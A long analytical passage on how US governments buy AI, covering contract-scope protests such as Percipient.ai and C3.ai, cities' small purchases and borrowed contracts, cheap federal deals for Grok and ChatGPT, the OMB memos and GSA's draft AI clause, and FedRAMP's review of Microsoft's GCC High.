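The Federal Circuit's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2024) describes what followed, taking the company's allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. When Percipient asked CACI to evaluate Mirage, CACI replied, "That ship has sailed." NGA called this an unfortunate miscommunication. CACI then responded well to a demonstration, but Percipient later learned that CACI intended to build its own software. In December 2021, an NGA representative who had seen Mirage said it met all of the agency's requirements for analysis. NGA tested it the following year,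 running four searches in twelve weeks. The agency then told Percipient that it had assessed Mirage as a machine-learning platform rather than as an analytical tool, and would not evaluate it more broadly.

Percipient sued in the Court of Federal Claims in January 2023. It accepted that NGA had properly issued Task Order 1 to CACI, but alleged that NGA had ignored the preference for commercial products, failed to make CACI research the market, let a contractor decide the agency's AI policy and acted in bad faith. The trial judge at first let the case proceed, then reconsidered and dismissed it in May 2023 under the bar on protesting orders.

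In June 2024, a three-judge appeal panel reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Stoll, writing for the majority, held that the bar covers protests against issuing an order, while Percipient was objecting to what NGA and CACI did afterwards. She thought the government's reading was far too broad because it would have barred protests about any work done under an order. The panel also held that Percipient could sue without having bid, because Mirage would have had a substantial chance of being chosen if NGA had followed the law. Judge Clevenger dissented, warning that thousands of subcontractors might bring cases and slow down major programmes, according to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*.

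In November 2024, less than six months after the panel ruled, the Federal Circuit's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. US* (2024) vacated the ruling and sent the case to the full court, which considered only who counts as an "interested party" entitled to sue. The full court's *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025), decided seven to four in August 2025, limits the term to actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest in who gets the contract. The decision ended Percipient's case because the company had not bid.

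Judge Hughes, for the majority, pointed out that Congress had twice considered letting subcontractors protest and decided against it. He suggested that a firm in Percipient's position could bid jointly with others. Judge Stoll, now in dissent, replied that the ruling effectively ended judicial review of the kind of violation Percipient alleged. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, joined the software company Snowflake and other commercial suppliers in urging the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court declined on January 12, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*.

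No court decided whether NGA had broken the law. The full court also left open how far the bar on protesting orders extends, and Judge Stoll's narrower reading no longer has force because the opinion containing it was vacated. If Percipient had won everything it asked for, NGA would have had to evaluate Mirage fairly, but nobody would have had to consider what might happen to people if the software misread an image.

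### A contract for "data analytics and AI services"

Suppose the benefits agency wants its assistant to rank claims for fraud checks, and a competitor argues that this needs a new contract. The outcome would probably depend on a few words in the existing contract, which were written before anyone had thought of this use.

| Question a judge would consider | Contract for "data analytics and AI services" | Contract for "software to draft letters to claimants" |
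|---|---|---|
| US: would bidders have expected this kind of work? | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| EU: is the contract now different in character, or would other firms have bid? | Hard to argue, since fraud-detection firms could have bid already | Arguably yes, since those firms had no reason to bid |
| UK: is this a kind of service the contract did not already provide for? | No | Probably |

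It is hard to think of a use of AI that would clearly fall outside the broad contract, although the contract would not cover security guards or 500 laptops. Breadth is also limited in the EU, where a buyer who describes a framework too vaguely risks a challenge at the start.

GAO has ruled similarly on AI orders. In the C3.ai case, the Defense Information Systems Agency planned to use an IT engineering contract worth up to $7.5 billion to order a platform on which the whole defence department could develop AI. C3.ai, an AI company that did not hold the contract, argued that the platform was out of scope. GAO disagreed, because the contract listed AI among its subjects and covered technologies that might not yet be mature when it was signed.

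JDSAT's protest involved a Navy medical contract that did not mention AI. The disputed order, worth about $4.1 million, included developing and deploying AI models to find improvements. GAO read a passage about automating "targeted data decision support processes" as covering this work. It accepted the Navy's explanation that AI had not been widespread enough to include when the contract was written almost five years earlier. It also held that the suppliers could have anticipated some AI work by 2025. These two findings are slightly hard to reconcile, and they suggest that a supplier signing a general technology contract today should expect orders for almost any kind of AI.

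Specific wording can produce the opposite result. GAO's *Ares Enterprise, LLC* (2026) concerned an Air Force purchasing agreement worth up to $5.7 billion, mainly for help desks and managing laptops, phones and printers. The Space Force used it to order much broader support for a base in Los Angeles, including running networks, writing new applications and handling privacy breaches. GAO reviewed each task and upheld the protest, partly because the agreement expressly left other kinds of service to later "waves" of purchasing.

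### Who objects, and about what

The protesters in all these cases were companies that wanted the work. C3.ai, JDSAT and Ares did not hold the contracts in question, but each could argue that an order outside the contract had to be opened to competition, which it might win. A benefits claimant is not competing for the work and cannot file a protest, even if the agency will use the new order to choose whose payments to investigate. The supplier receiving the order has no reason to object either. A competitor might object, but it would have no complaint if it won the contract to rank the claimants itself.

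This reverses an older view of who was harmed. In 1956, the court that then heard these disputes said that purchasing laws existed for the public's benefit, and so "it is only the public who has a cause for complaint", but it found another legal basis for letting a losing bidder sue. Later judges welcomed such lawsuits and described losing bidders as private enforcers of the public interest in honest purchasing. Relying on bidders works reasonably well when the public's interest is in a fair price or an unrigged competition, but much less well when the concern is a model that wrongly flags disabled claimants, because no bidder loses money over that.

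English courts have occasionally heard challenges from other people. In *Gottlieb v Winchester City Council* (2015), a resident who was also a councillor persuaded a judge that the council should have held a new competition before changing a development contract. Two years later, in *Wylde v Waverley Borough Council*, another judge held that a group of local objectors had no standing to bring a similar case. If such a challenge succeeds, it leads to a new competition, and the new contract can still include the same use.

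Defenders of the present rules can fairly reply that procurement law was designed to protect competition, and that contract judges are poorly placed to decide whether a fraud model is fair. Broad contracts also have advantages. FTS2000 was meant to run for ten years, and T3 became widely available only after the competition. Without a broad contract, GSA might have had to either keep old technology or hold a new competition each time the technology advanced. The Defense Information Systems Agency argued that using one company to bring AI products together would speed up security approval and reduce the risk that the products would be incompatible. It added that the government had limited expertise to judge them.

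Narrowing every contract would lose some of these benefits, and it would catch harmful uses only by accident. GAO objected to the privacy work in the Ares case because it had little to do with laptops and phones. The Space Force could put the same work in a properly competed contract without anyone asking how it would affect the people whose data had leaked.

The narrow wording did lead the contracting officer's technical representative to question, before the Space Force placed the order, whether the records and privacy tasks belonged under the agreement. The official managing the agreement and CACI, its lead supplier, both said that they did.

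## Low-price deals, borrowed contracts and enterprise agreements

The official in the Ares case could question the privacy work because someone had described it and asked whether it belonged under the agreement. Governments get much of their AI without that step. An employee may buy a subscription on a government card, a city may adopt a contract that another government negotiated, or an agency may switch on a product it already has under an enterprise agreement. This is a single contract that gives a whole organisation, or several, access to a supplier's products on common terms. If a government ties its AI checks to signing a contract, it may never check these products, or it may have run the checks years earlier on a different product.

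### What nineteen city employees described

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* provides the best evidence on the first two paths. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking them to talk through how their city would buy an AI system. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

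The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts, partly because city staff were wary of academics they did not know. Ten of the 19 worked in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000, so the practices they described are probably not typical of American local government. Sixteen worked in IT or innovation departments, where staff know much less about the purchases that don't reach them than about those that do.

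In a full purchase, a department describes its needs in a request for proposals, suppliers reply, and a panel scores the replies. In one city, ten evaluators scored each supplier from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three for live demonstrations. The city and the chosen supplier then agree on a contract, which in some cities the council has to approve.

Cities that wanted to control AI mostly began by adding questions and terms to these documents. Several took them from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Suppliers use the coalition's factsheet to report what data they trained the system on and how they tested it. The coalition's model contract terms require the supplier to plan for AI incidents and let the city monitor and audit the system. But a city can use the factsheet only if it asks for proposals, and the contract terms only if it negotiates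 a contract.

| Path | Who asks suppliers for proposals | Whose terms apply | When the buyer can add AI conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | The buyer | Terms the buyer negotiated | In the request, the scoring and the contract |
| Purchase below a value threshold | Nobody | The supplier's standard terms | Usually never |
| Borrowed contract | Another government, earlier | Terms the other government negotiated | Only if the buyer reopens the terms |
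| Enterprise agreement | A central buyer, if anyone, at the start | Terms the central buyer negotiated | At the start, at renewal, or in an order that sets its own conditions |

The study concludes that most AI reaches cities without a formal competition. That is plausible, and the interviewees gave many examples, but 19 interviews cannot establish the share. Nobody in the study counted purchases, and in some of the cities a count would have been impossible.

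### Small purchases

A value threshold is a sum below which staff may buy something without a competition and often without telling anyone. A procurement director told the researchers that thresholds exist to "triage risk", with the most expensive projects treated as the riskiest. This works reasonably well for goods like office chairs, because the city loses roughly what it paid if they turn out to be bad.

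With AI, most of the possible loss falls on people other than the buyer, and the price is a poor guide to its size. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool whose supplier could have used recordings of residents' information to improve its own models. Another city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. The researchers also cite New Orleans, where the software company Palantir donated predictive policing technology as philanthropy. Zick and colleagues describe a city that paid a company to film parking in one square and analyse the footage with AI. The square was in a neighbourhood that police had historically watched too closely, but the study was small enough to fall below the threshold for the full purchasing process.

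Pilots are small by design, so a threshold will exempt most of them, even though a pilot is where a government first learns what a system does. Zick and colleagues want every AI purchase to go through at least a short check to confirm that the risk is low. This would close the gap, but experts are scarce. A short check by a non-expert might catch the parking cameras but probably not a subtler problem in the data.

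Thresholds do not have to work this way. One of the seven cities centrally reviewed anything involving a company, including gifts, reasoning that even a donation comes with a contract and a scope of work. An IT leader in another city said his department often learned of cheap purchases only after staff had made them.

### Borrowed contracts

Borrowing a contract, which American officials call piggybacking, means buying on terms that another government has already agreed with a supplier. The borrower saves months of work because the other government has run the competition and negotiated the terms. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* reports that borrowers often do not reopen the terms to add their own, so cities' new AI conditions never applied to these purchases.

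The researchers report this pattern without testing its causes, but their interviews suggest some. A city borrows a contract to avoid negotiating, so reopening the terms gives up much of the benefit. Staff also doubted that asking would get them anything. They described suppliers who refused to amend contracts, would not fill in AI factsheets, and called basic performance information proprietary. A small city that wants to buy 40 licences on a big state's terms has little to bargain with. Changing the terms may also be legally risky, because the borrower skips its own competition on the grounds that another government has already held one, and that justification weakens as the borrower rewrites more of the terms.

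Cities seldom renegotiated their own contracts either. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to, but only after the AI had caused harm. A borrower also took no part in the evaluation. Suppose a state tests a benefits chatbot on questions from its own residents and a city then borrows the contract. The city gets the state's price and liability clause, but it won't know how the chatbot handles the city's housing rules unless it does its own testing.

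### Reviews outside purchasing

Three of the seven cities responded by setting up an AI review that applies however a tool is acquired. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens an IT ticket, and trained IT staff assess the risks before the city acquires it. Some cities then add conditions for high-risk systems, such as rules for staff, public reporting and regular monitoring. The main advantage is that the review can cover free tools, gifts and subscriptions, which purchasing officers would not otherwise see.

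These reviews still relied on purchasing systems to find out what people were buying. One city built its AI review into an online system that handled all its purchases, and an analyst there was "pretty confident" of catching any AI that came through. Most of the other cities had no such system, and their IT staff got involved only when someone started a formal competition. An employee who doesn't know about the form, or who signs up for a free account at home, can bypass either arrangement.

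Reviewers also need the power to reject purchases. In one city, where policy required purchases to pass an AI review, an official turned down a supplier that would not disclose how well its model performed. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

A review before acquisition does little to catch AI that a supplier adds later. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uneasy about its AI notetaker, but it could do this because Zoom was easy to replace. Employees had more trouble with AI features in software the city could not run without.

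### Forty-two cents

The federal government has gone further with low prices than any city pilot. GSA's OneGov agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers Grok models to federal agencies for $0.42 per organisation for 18 months, until March 2027. OpenAI had earlier offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency.

At these prices, an order's cost does not indicate its risk, and no sensible price threshold would separate one of these orders from another. In the Canadian McKinsey files, officials reliably checked that the price matched the standing offer and that the money was available. A 42-cent order would pass both checks, but officials would learn nothing about its risk from them.

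GSA argues that the public benefits when every agency can use the best models. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads its purchasing arm, said that wide access was essential to "the efficient, accountable government that taxpayers deserve". The deal also includes training and xAI engineers to help agencies use the models. The practical case is good too, because an agency can try a tool on its own work before spending much money, and a small agency gets the same price as a large one. When the White House (2025) announced its new AI policies, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, had blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". A near-free central deal removes many of these obstacles.

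The deals fit less well with OMB's purchasing memo, which is one of those policies. A footnote in the memo suggests that agencies could favour suppliers who avoid bulk pricing, exclusive discounts and other arrangements that concentrate spending. Such arrangements could make a buyer dependent on one supplier, so that it has to pay whatever the supplier charges. GSA's deals with several AI companies reduce this risk for the government as a whole, but not for an agency that builds its work around one of them.

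The federal purchasing memo and the separate rules on high-impact AI uses apply to these orders whatever the price, and by law most large civilian departments need their chief information officer's approval for any IT contract. But a low price removes the steps that usually prompt someone to ask what a purchase is for, such as a budget request or a senior official's signature. A risky use may therefore go unnoticed even though it still requires review.

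### An enterprise agreement after the award

The Grok deal also shows what happens after a central buyer signs an enterprise agreement. GSA settles the price and general terms. An agency then orders through GSA's normal purchasing channels, and xAI's engineers help it connect the models to its systems. Agencies can later take what the announcement calls an upgrade path to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits, and security aligned with FedRAMP and Defense Department levels. When the price lapses in March 2027, an agency has to pay more, switch to another product or stop using Grok.

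An ordinary purchasing review is most likely to happen at the upgrade or at the end of the offer, when the cost becomes visible again. By then staff may have used the models for more than a year. The reviewer would be deciding whether to keep paying for something people already rely on, which is harder to refuse than a new request. A new use that needs no extra capacity, such as summarising a few hundred case files, might not lead to an upgrade at all.

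In the summer of 2025, the US Army announced an enterprise agreement with Palantir that combined 75 contracts and allowed up to $10 billion of orders over as long as ten years. The Army has not promised to spend that much. Combining contracts can bring volume discounts and cut paperwork, but it may also mean fewer separate renewal dates, which gave officers some reason to look at what each contract was for.

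Whether a deal totals $42 or lets the Army buy up to $10 billion, only the individual orders can show what the software is being bought to do. If an order lists "platform licences", the agreement and the order together may still not describe a use. OMB's purchasing memo would not necessarily help, because it excludes AI bought as a component of a national security system, a category that includes many military systems.

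### Two memos on AI added after signing

Once a contract is running, the buyer depends on the supplier to say when it adds AI. The federal government has had two sets of instructions on this. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), an OMB memo known as M-24-18, told officials they should require contractors to give notice before integrating new AI features or components. After receiving notice, an agency should use its standard processes to decide whether it was managing the risks well enough before accepting the change. If a feature could affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to make sure its use complied with all relevant rules.

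This was a fairly complete re-review trigger for supplier changes. It called for the supplier to tell the agency about a new feature, and for the agency to review the feature before it was used. But most of it used the word "should", so an agency with a reason to do otherwise had some room to depart from it.

The 2025 replacement, M-25-22, retains the notice provision but weakens it. OMB now says that agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring notice of new AI enhancements, features or components. They should also ensure, before release, that the use will follow the rules on AI risk. The memo drops the explicit step in which an agency decides whether to accept the supplier's proposal. Yet the advice on notice appears in a list of subjects that contracts "must" address where applicable, and it cites another part of the memo as requiring it. That part covers a shared library of good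 practice, so the citation looks like a numbering error left over from an earlier draft.

| | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) | GSA draft clause (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI changes | Agencies should require it before new features | Agencies should consider requiring it before new features | Contractor must give 30 days' notice of planned material changes |
| Before the change takes effect | Agency should check the risks, then accept | Agency should ensure the use will comply with the rules | Agency can use the notice period to respond |
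| Contracts covered | New contracts for AI affecting rights or safety from 1 December 2024; other new solicitations and renewals from 23 March 2025 | New solicitations and renewals from 30 September 2025 | GSA contracts under which a language model will process government data, if GSA adopts the clause |
| AI embedded in common commercial products | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Young signed her memo on September 24, 2024. From December 1, new contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to follow all of it, including the provision on notice of new features. Existing contracts of that kind had the same deadline but only had to follow certain sections, which did not include that provision. Each memo's general rules applied to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo, and to renewals from the same point. For Young's memo, that date was March 23, 2025,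 and OMB withdrew the whole memo eleven days later, on April 3. The stronger version therefore covered the riskiest new contracts for about four months and other contracts for less than two weeks, which is probably too short to show whether it would have worked.

For the next six months, neither memo's general contract rules applied to new solicitations. The Grok agreement dates from September 2025, at the end of that period. The 2025 memo would apply to the agreement if the government used an option to extend it, but the rules on high-impact uses apply regardless of when a contract was signed.

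The 2024 and 2025 memos both exclude ordinary software with AI inside it. They take this exclusion from a federal statute, the Advancing American AI Act, which calls such software a "common commercial product". To apply the exclusion, an agency asks whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The 2024 memo gave the example of a word processor customised for an agency, which would probably be covered by the memo's rules. The 2025 memo drops this example, but the test still distinguishes customised products, so the omission may change little.

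The exclusion makes sense for spelling correction. It makes less sense for the AI that city employees described, which arrived inside enterprise software that they already used and could not turn off. If such software counts as a common commercial product, the advice on notice does not apply to it. An agency would still have to review a high-impact use of a new feature, but it might have to discover the feature on its own.

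The 2025 memo is stronger on testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has chosen, which the supplier should not be able to access. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard before release, or that the supplier go back to the old one. For the benefits agency's letter-writing assistant, a quarterly test on the agency's own letters could reveal that a new model was misstating deadlines, even if the supplier had said nothing. It would not reveal that staff had started using the assistant on case files, because the test would not include any.

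Both memos also cover uses the buyer has not yet thought of. When agencies were buying AI capacity without knowing all its future uses, Young told them to decide during planning whether the contract had to support uses affecting rights or safety. OMB now asks them to identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses and make a first judgement about whether any will be high-impact. These questions are sensible for an agency buying a system for itself. But someone negotiating ChatGPT or Grok for the whole government can foresee nearly every use, so the answer is bound to be yes, and that answer gives little help to the official who places a particular order two years later.

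### GSA's draft clause

GSA has tried to write firmer terms. It released a first draft of an AI clause for its contracts on March 6, 2026, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. After industry objected, it published a much-revised version on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on that version until August 3. According to the notice, this version is a draft that GSA may later adopt through formal rulemaking or a deviation (an authorised departure from the standard regulations).

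The June draft covers large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, when they will process government data. It does not apply if the model is embedded in a common commercial product or is "incidental" to what the government is buying. Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from an association of companies that sell to the government, reproduces the main terms on change:

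- The contractor must give at least 30 days' written notice before a planned material change, which includes adding, replacing or materially changing a model or the company that develops or runs it.
- The contractor must report within seven days of identifying any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the output less accurate or truthful. The report must explain how the contractor evaluated the change and what new limitations it found.
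- If the contract sets no other date, the contractor has 120 days after starting work to disclose which models it uses or makes available.

Another term requires only reasonable efforts when a model's version changes. The 30 days' notice of larger changes would be most useful if an agency could try the new model before the switch. With enough staff time, it could give both models the same 200 letters and compare their mistakes to find out whether the change was significant enough to need a fresh review. The 120-day limit is much less helpful, because a model could draft letters for nearly four months before the contracting officer learned its name.

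The March version of the draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version limits the licence to the specific purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. The law firm treats this limit as a protection for contractors, and PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed it.

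The narrower licence could also protect the public, though nobody seems to have designed it to. Under the March wording, the benefits agency could have moved its assistant from drafting letters to ranking fraud cases without changing the licence. Under the June wording, an order for drafting letters would not permit the ranking, so the agency would have to change the order first, and someone might ask why. But the supplier has the right to complain about a breach, and a supplier that charges by usage would probably welcome the extra work. An order for "AI services" would also allow both uses, so the protection depends on officials stating a specific purpose in the order, which they often fail to do.

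### What the contractors object to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it, arguing among other things that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Microsoft and Nvidia raised concerns about the clause's effects on third-party and open models.

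Much of the argument is over changes that contractors don't control. Many contractors build services on a model that another company runs, and they may learn that it has changed only from the developer's release notes, so they cannot promise 30 days' warning. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants the duty to give notice to cover only changes that the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures. This seems fair to contractors, but agencies would sometimes learn of a change after it happened. The objection is much weaker when the developer itself makes the deal with the government, as xAI did for Grok, because the developer knows when it plans to replace a model.

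Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a different problem. The draft requires contractors to pass some duties down to the companies that develop and operate the models they use. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so it could not meet those duties and the rule would exclude its models. PSC also called the requirement unworkable for these developers. The contractor running a downloaded model can at least report changes without the publisher's help, because the model stays the same until somebody replaces or retrains it.

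The coalition's proposed changes to scope would have larger effects. It wants to exempt AI "used with, integrated into, or embedded in" any commercial product, and wants GSA to confirm that this includes enterprise software with AI assistants. It argues that a word processor that calls a model over the internet carries the same risk as one with the model built in, which is hard to dispute. But most AI that agencies buy is commercial, so the exemption as worded could remove much of what the clause covers. Agencies would also lose notice about the products in which city employees had found new AI hardest to refuse.

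A related disagreement is about when to decide whether the clause applies. The coalition expects contracting officers to insert it into large framework contracts as a precaution, before they know whether any order will involve a language model. The coalition wants a documented finding first that government data will go through a model, and it wants GSA to say that the clause can apply to a single order or part of one. Deciding order by order would spare suppliers pointless paperwork and make someone look at each order. But it would fail whenever that person did not realise the order included AI, as happened with the welfare case management system that Zick and colleagues describe.

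The coalition also suggests that GSA negotiate directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it accepts, instead of making every contractor pass the terms along. The bargaining would then fall to the one buyer large enough to do it effectively, and contractors could stop asking developers for promises they won't give. But this would create another approved list, and GSA would have to decide how a new model affects a company's place on it.

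## Cloud security accreditation and its reuse across agencies

The federal government already has a central list of products approved for cloud security, much like the list the coalition suggests. FedRAMP has kept it since 2011, long enough to show what happens when many agencies rely on one review. Before then, each agency checked cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, describes its approach as "do once, use many times".

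### From boundary to listing

A cloud service runs on the supplier's computers, and agencies reach it over the internet. Security accreditation starts by drawing a boundary around the parts to be assessed, including connections to outside services. Assessors do not examine anything outside that boundary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, for example, describes a separate version of the product with fewer features than the commercial one. The FedRAMP web version offers only the basic chat mode, so an official who uses ChatGPT at home may expect features it lacks.

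GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) sets out the route that most services took until recently:

1. The supplier finds an agency willing to sponsor it, usually one that wants to use the service.
2. The supplier writes a security plan, which describes the required controls (encryption, for example) and how the service meets them.
3. An accredited assessment firm, which the supplier hires and pays, tests the controls and reports the results.
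4. The supplier lists the remaining weaknesses, with dates for fixing them.
5. The agency reviews this whole package, decides whether to accept the risk and issues its own authorisation.
6. FedRAMP staff review the package and, once they are satisfied, mark the service as authorised on a public website called the Marketplace.

A second route replaced the sponsor's review with one by a board of chief information officers from GSA and the defence and homeland security departments. FedRAMP closed that route in May 2024 and paused the applications already on it. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) complained that this left suppliers with indefinite uncertainty and continuing costs.

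Suppliers must prove more when a security failure could do more harm. The low level was for services where a failure would have limited effects, moderate for serious effects, and high for severe or catastrophic ones. About three-quarters of the authorisations GAO counted in April 2023 were moderate. In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed its authorisations "certifications" and replaced the levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to low, moderate and high.

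The levels measure the harm from data that leaks, gets corrupted or becomes unavailable, not the harm from a wrong answer by a system that is working as designed. The benefits agency could use the same claimant records to draft letters and to rank claims for fraud checks, and both uses might need the same level of security.

### What a second agency reuses

An agency that wants a service already on the list can read the existing package instead of commissioning a new assessment. It still decides for itself whether to authorise the service, and it sends FedRAMP a copy of its authorisation letter. It also does some of the security work, such as deciding who gets an account and training those users. A summary in the package shows which controls are the supplier's job and which are the agency's.

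Reuse has grown quickly. The 24 largest agencies had 390 authorisations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. By then the Marketplace listed 300 authorised services, so each averaged about five authorisations from these agencies.

But agencies do not always accept each other's work. Barbaccia, the federal official who had blamed outdated processes for slow AI adoption, said reuse depended on a change of culture. "We need to trust one another," he said in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

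Agencies had some reason to be cautious. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined the files of ten systems at four agencies, all of which ran on popular FedRAMP-authorised services. GAO warned that the results might not apply elsewhere.

| What GAO looked for | Systems with a complete record |
|---|---|
| Summary dividing the controls between agency and supplier | 10 of 10 |
| Description of what the system does for the agency's work | 9 of 10 |
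| Description of the system's boundary | 6 of 10 |
| Letter authorising the cloud service | 5 of 10 |
| Summary of test results for the controls GAO selected | 3 of 10 |
| Copy of the authorisation letter sent to FedRAMP | 3 of 10 |
| Description of how the agency carries out its selected controls | 1 of 10 |

The second row is surprisingly good. Nine of these ten security plans described what the system was for, as federal security guidelines require, whereas only one of the 19 McKinsey call-ups had its own statement of work. If the benefits agency's plan said that its assistant drafts letters, a later reviewer could compare the fraud ranking with that description. But the description is meant to help security staff, who would not normally ask whether a ranking is fair. It can also go out of date. For five of the ten systems, agencies could not fully show that the responsible official had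 approved the plan, mostly because they had no record of anyone approving later changes.

FedRAMP uses the letters to track which agencies rely on a service. When a letter is missing, FedRAMP may be slow to warn the agency that a supplier has lost its authorisation or had a security incident.

Many agencies also used services that had never been through FedRAMP, although OMB had required them to use the programme since 2014. In GAO's survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported doing so. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Some officials said that no authorised service met their needs, and one agency had issued its own authorisation because the supplier was taking so long to get through the process. By early fiscal 2023, nine agencies still reported using unauthorised services. GAO said this was partly because OMB had not properly checked whether agencies complied.

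Agencies disagreed about whether FedRAMP had improved security. Eleven told GAO that it had made their data more secure, ten said security had stayed the same, and one said its data had become less secure because the agency had lost control and insight. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that FedRAMP had not made security noticeably worse.

### Cost and delay

Suppliers told GAO that getting a service authorised cost an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million. Agencies estimated that sponsoring one cost them between about $12,000 and $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had sponsored 27 services, estimated its cost at about $380,000 per service.

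These ranges are of limited use because the figures cover different costs. One supplier's $367,000 covered only the assessment firm, while a small company's $3 million also included staff, contractors and rebuilding its infrastructure to meet federal rules. The agency figures are for sponsoring a service, not reusing another agency's authorisation, so they can't be used to estimate how much reuse saves. OMB did not know the true costs, although it created FedRAMP partly to reduce them.

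The work and expense of sponsoring a cloud service put agencies off. Five of the six agencies GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time. Four suppliers had struggled to find a sponsor, and some reported that agencies wanted the product but did not want the responsibility of going first.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable average for how long the whole process took. Suppliers complained about slow reviews by agencies, FedRAMP and the board, and one waited several months for the board to answer requests for an update. FedRAMP has since become much faster at its own part. It completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to the FedRAMP timeline. In December 2025, its director reported that staff were processing agencies' packages in less than the 30-day target. That target covers only the last step, after the supplier, the assessment firm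 and the agency have done their work.

### Five years of GCC High

The best-documented failure of this process is the review of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. It includes email, the Teams meeting software and many other services. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the review from internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

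The Justice Department sponsored Microsoft's GCC High. Microsoft hired an assessment firm, Coalfire, and later replaced it with Kratos. Justice also did its own evaluation, and in early 2020 its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, authorised GCC High. It was soon in use across the department. The Marketplace listed the product as "in process".

FedRAMP began its review that April and asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the software encrypted it. Microsoft replied that producing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy, but it did not show where along the way data was encrypted and decrypted. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, Microsoft's main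 contact for the review, conceded that the company's diagrams always lacked something, but blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard.

This went on for more than three years. Then, in the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole emails from senior officials. The White House asked for a briefing. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, came away believing that it would support him if he stood firm, and in October he ended the GCC High review. He told Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, and still did not have the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted an authorisation, it would have to start again. (480 hours is about twelve weeks of work for one person, so much of the delay was probably waiting.)

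Microsoft and its customer, the Justice Department, both objected. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of Justice and the assessment firm. Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, sat on Microsoft's side of the table and supported him. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says that the hiring had nothing to do with the review, and that she stands by the evaluation behind her decision.

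Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the diagrams and examined other evidence. The reviewers got through only two services, email and Microsoft Teams. They found basic problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed weaknesses, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies about unknown risks.

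Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had fixed problems where it could and had since met the conditions. It also said it had never received the 2024 team's criticisms. GSA defended FedRAMP in general terms and pointed to reforms since 2020, but did not answer written questions about GCC High.

### Why refusal became expensive

The 2024 team approved GCC-H even though it could not vouch for the product. It recorded as a reason that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". The rules had let these agencies use it before FedRAMP finished its review.

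The Justice Department could start using GCC High as soon as it had signed its own authorisation. Other agencies took that signature to mean that the product met federal standards, and the Marketplace listing gave Microsoft free publicity. Microsoft also sold GCC High to defence contractors, who had to use cloud products that met FedRAMP standards, and by late 2023 some of them worried that they were breaking the rules. Each new customer made refusing authorisation more disruptive, although the reviewers knew little more about the product's encryption than in 2020.

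Justice's position also changed. A sponsor is supposed to judge a product before relying on it, but by 2023 the department would have found it costly and technically difficult to stop using it. Rogers would also have been the official most exposed to blame if hackers got in without FedRAMP having approved the product. Justice put pressure on FedRAMP, although it was the department best placed to get answers from Microsoft.

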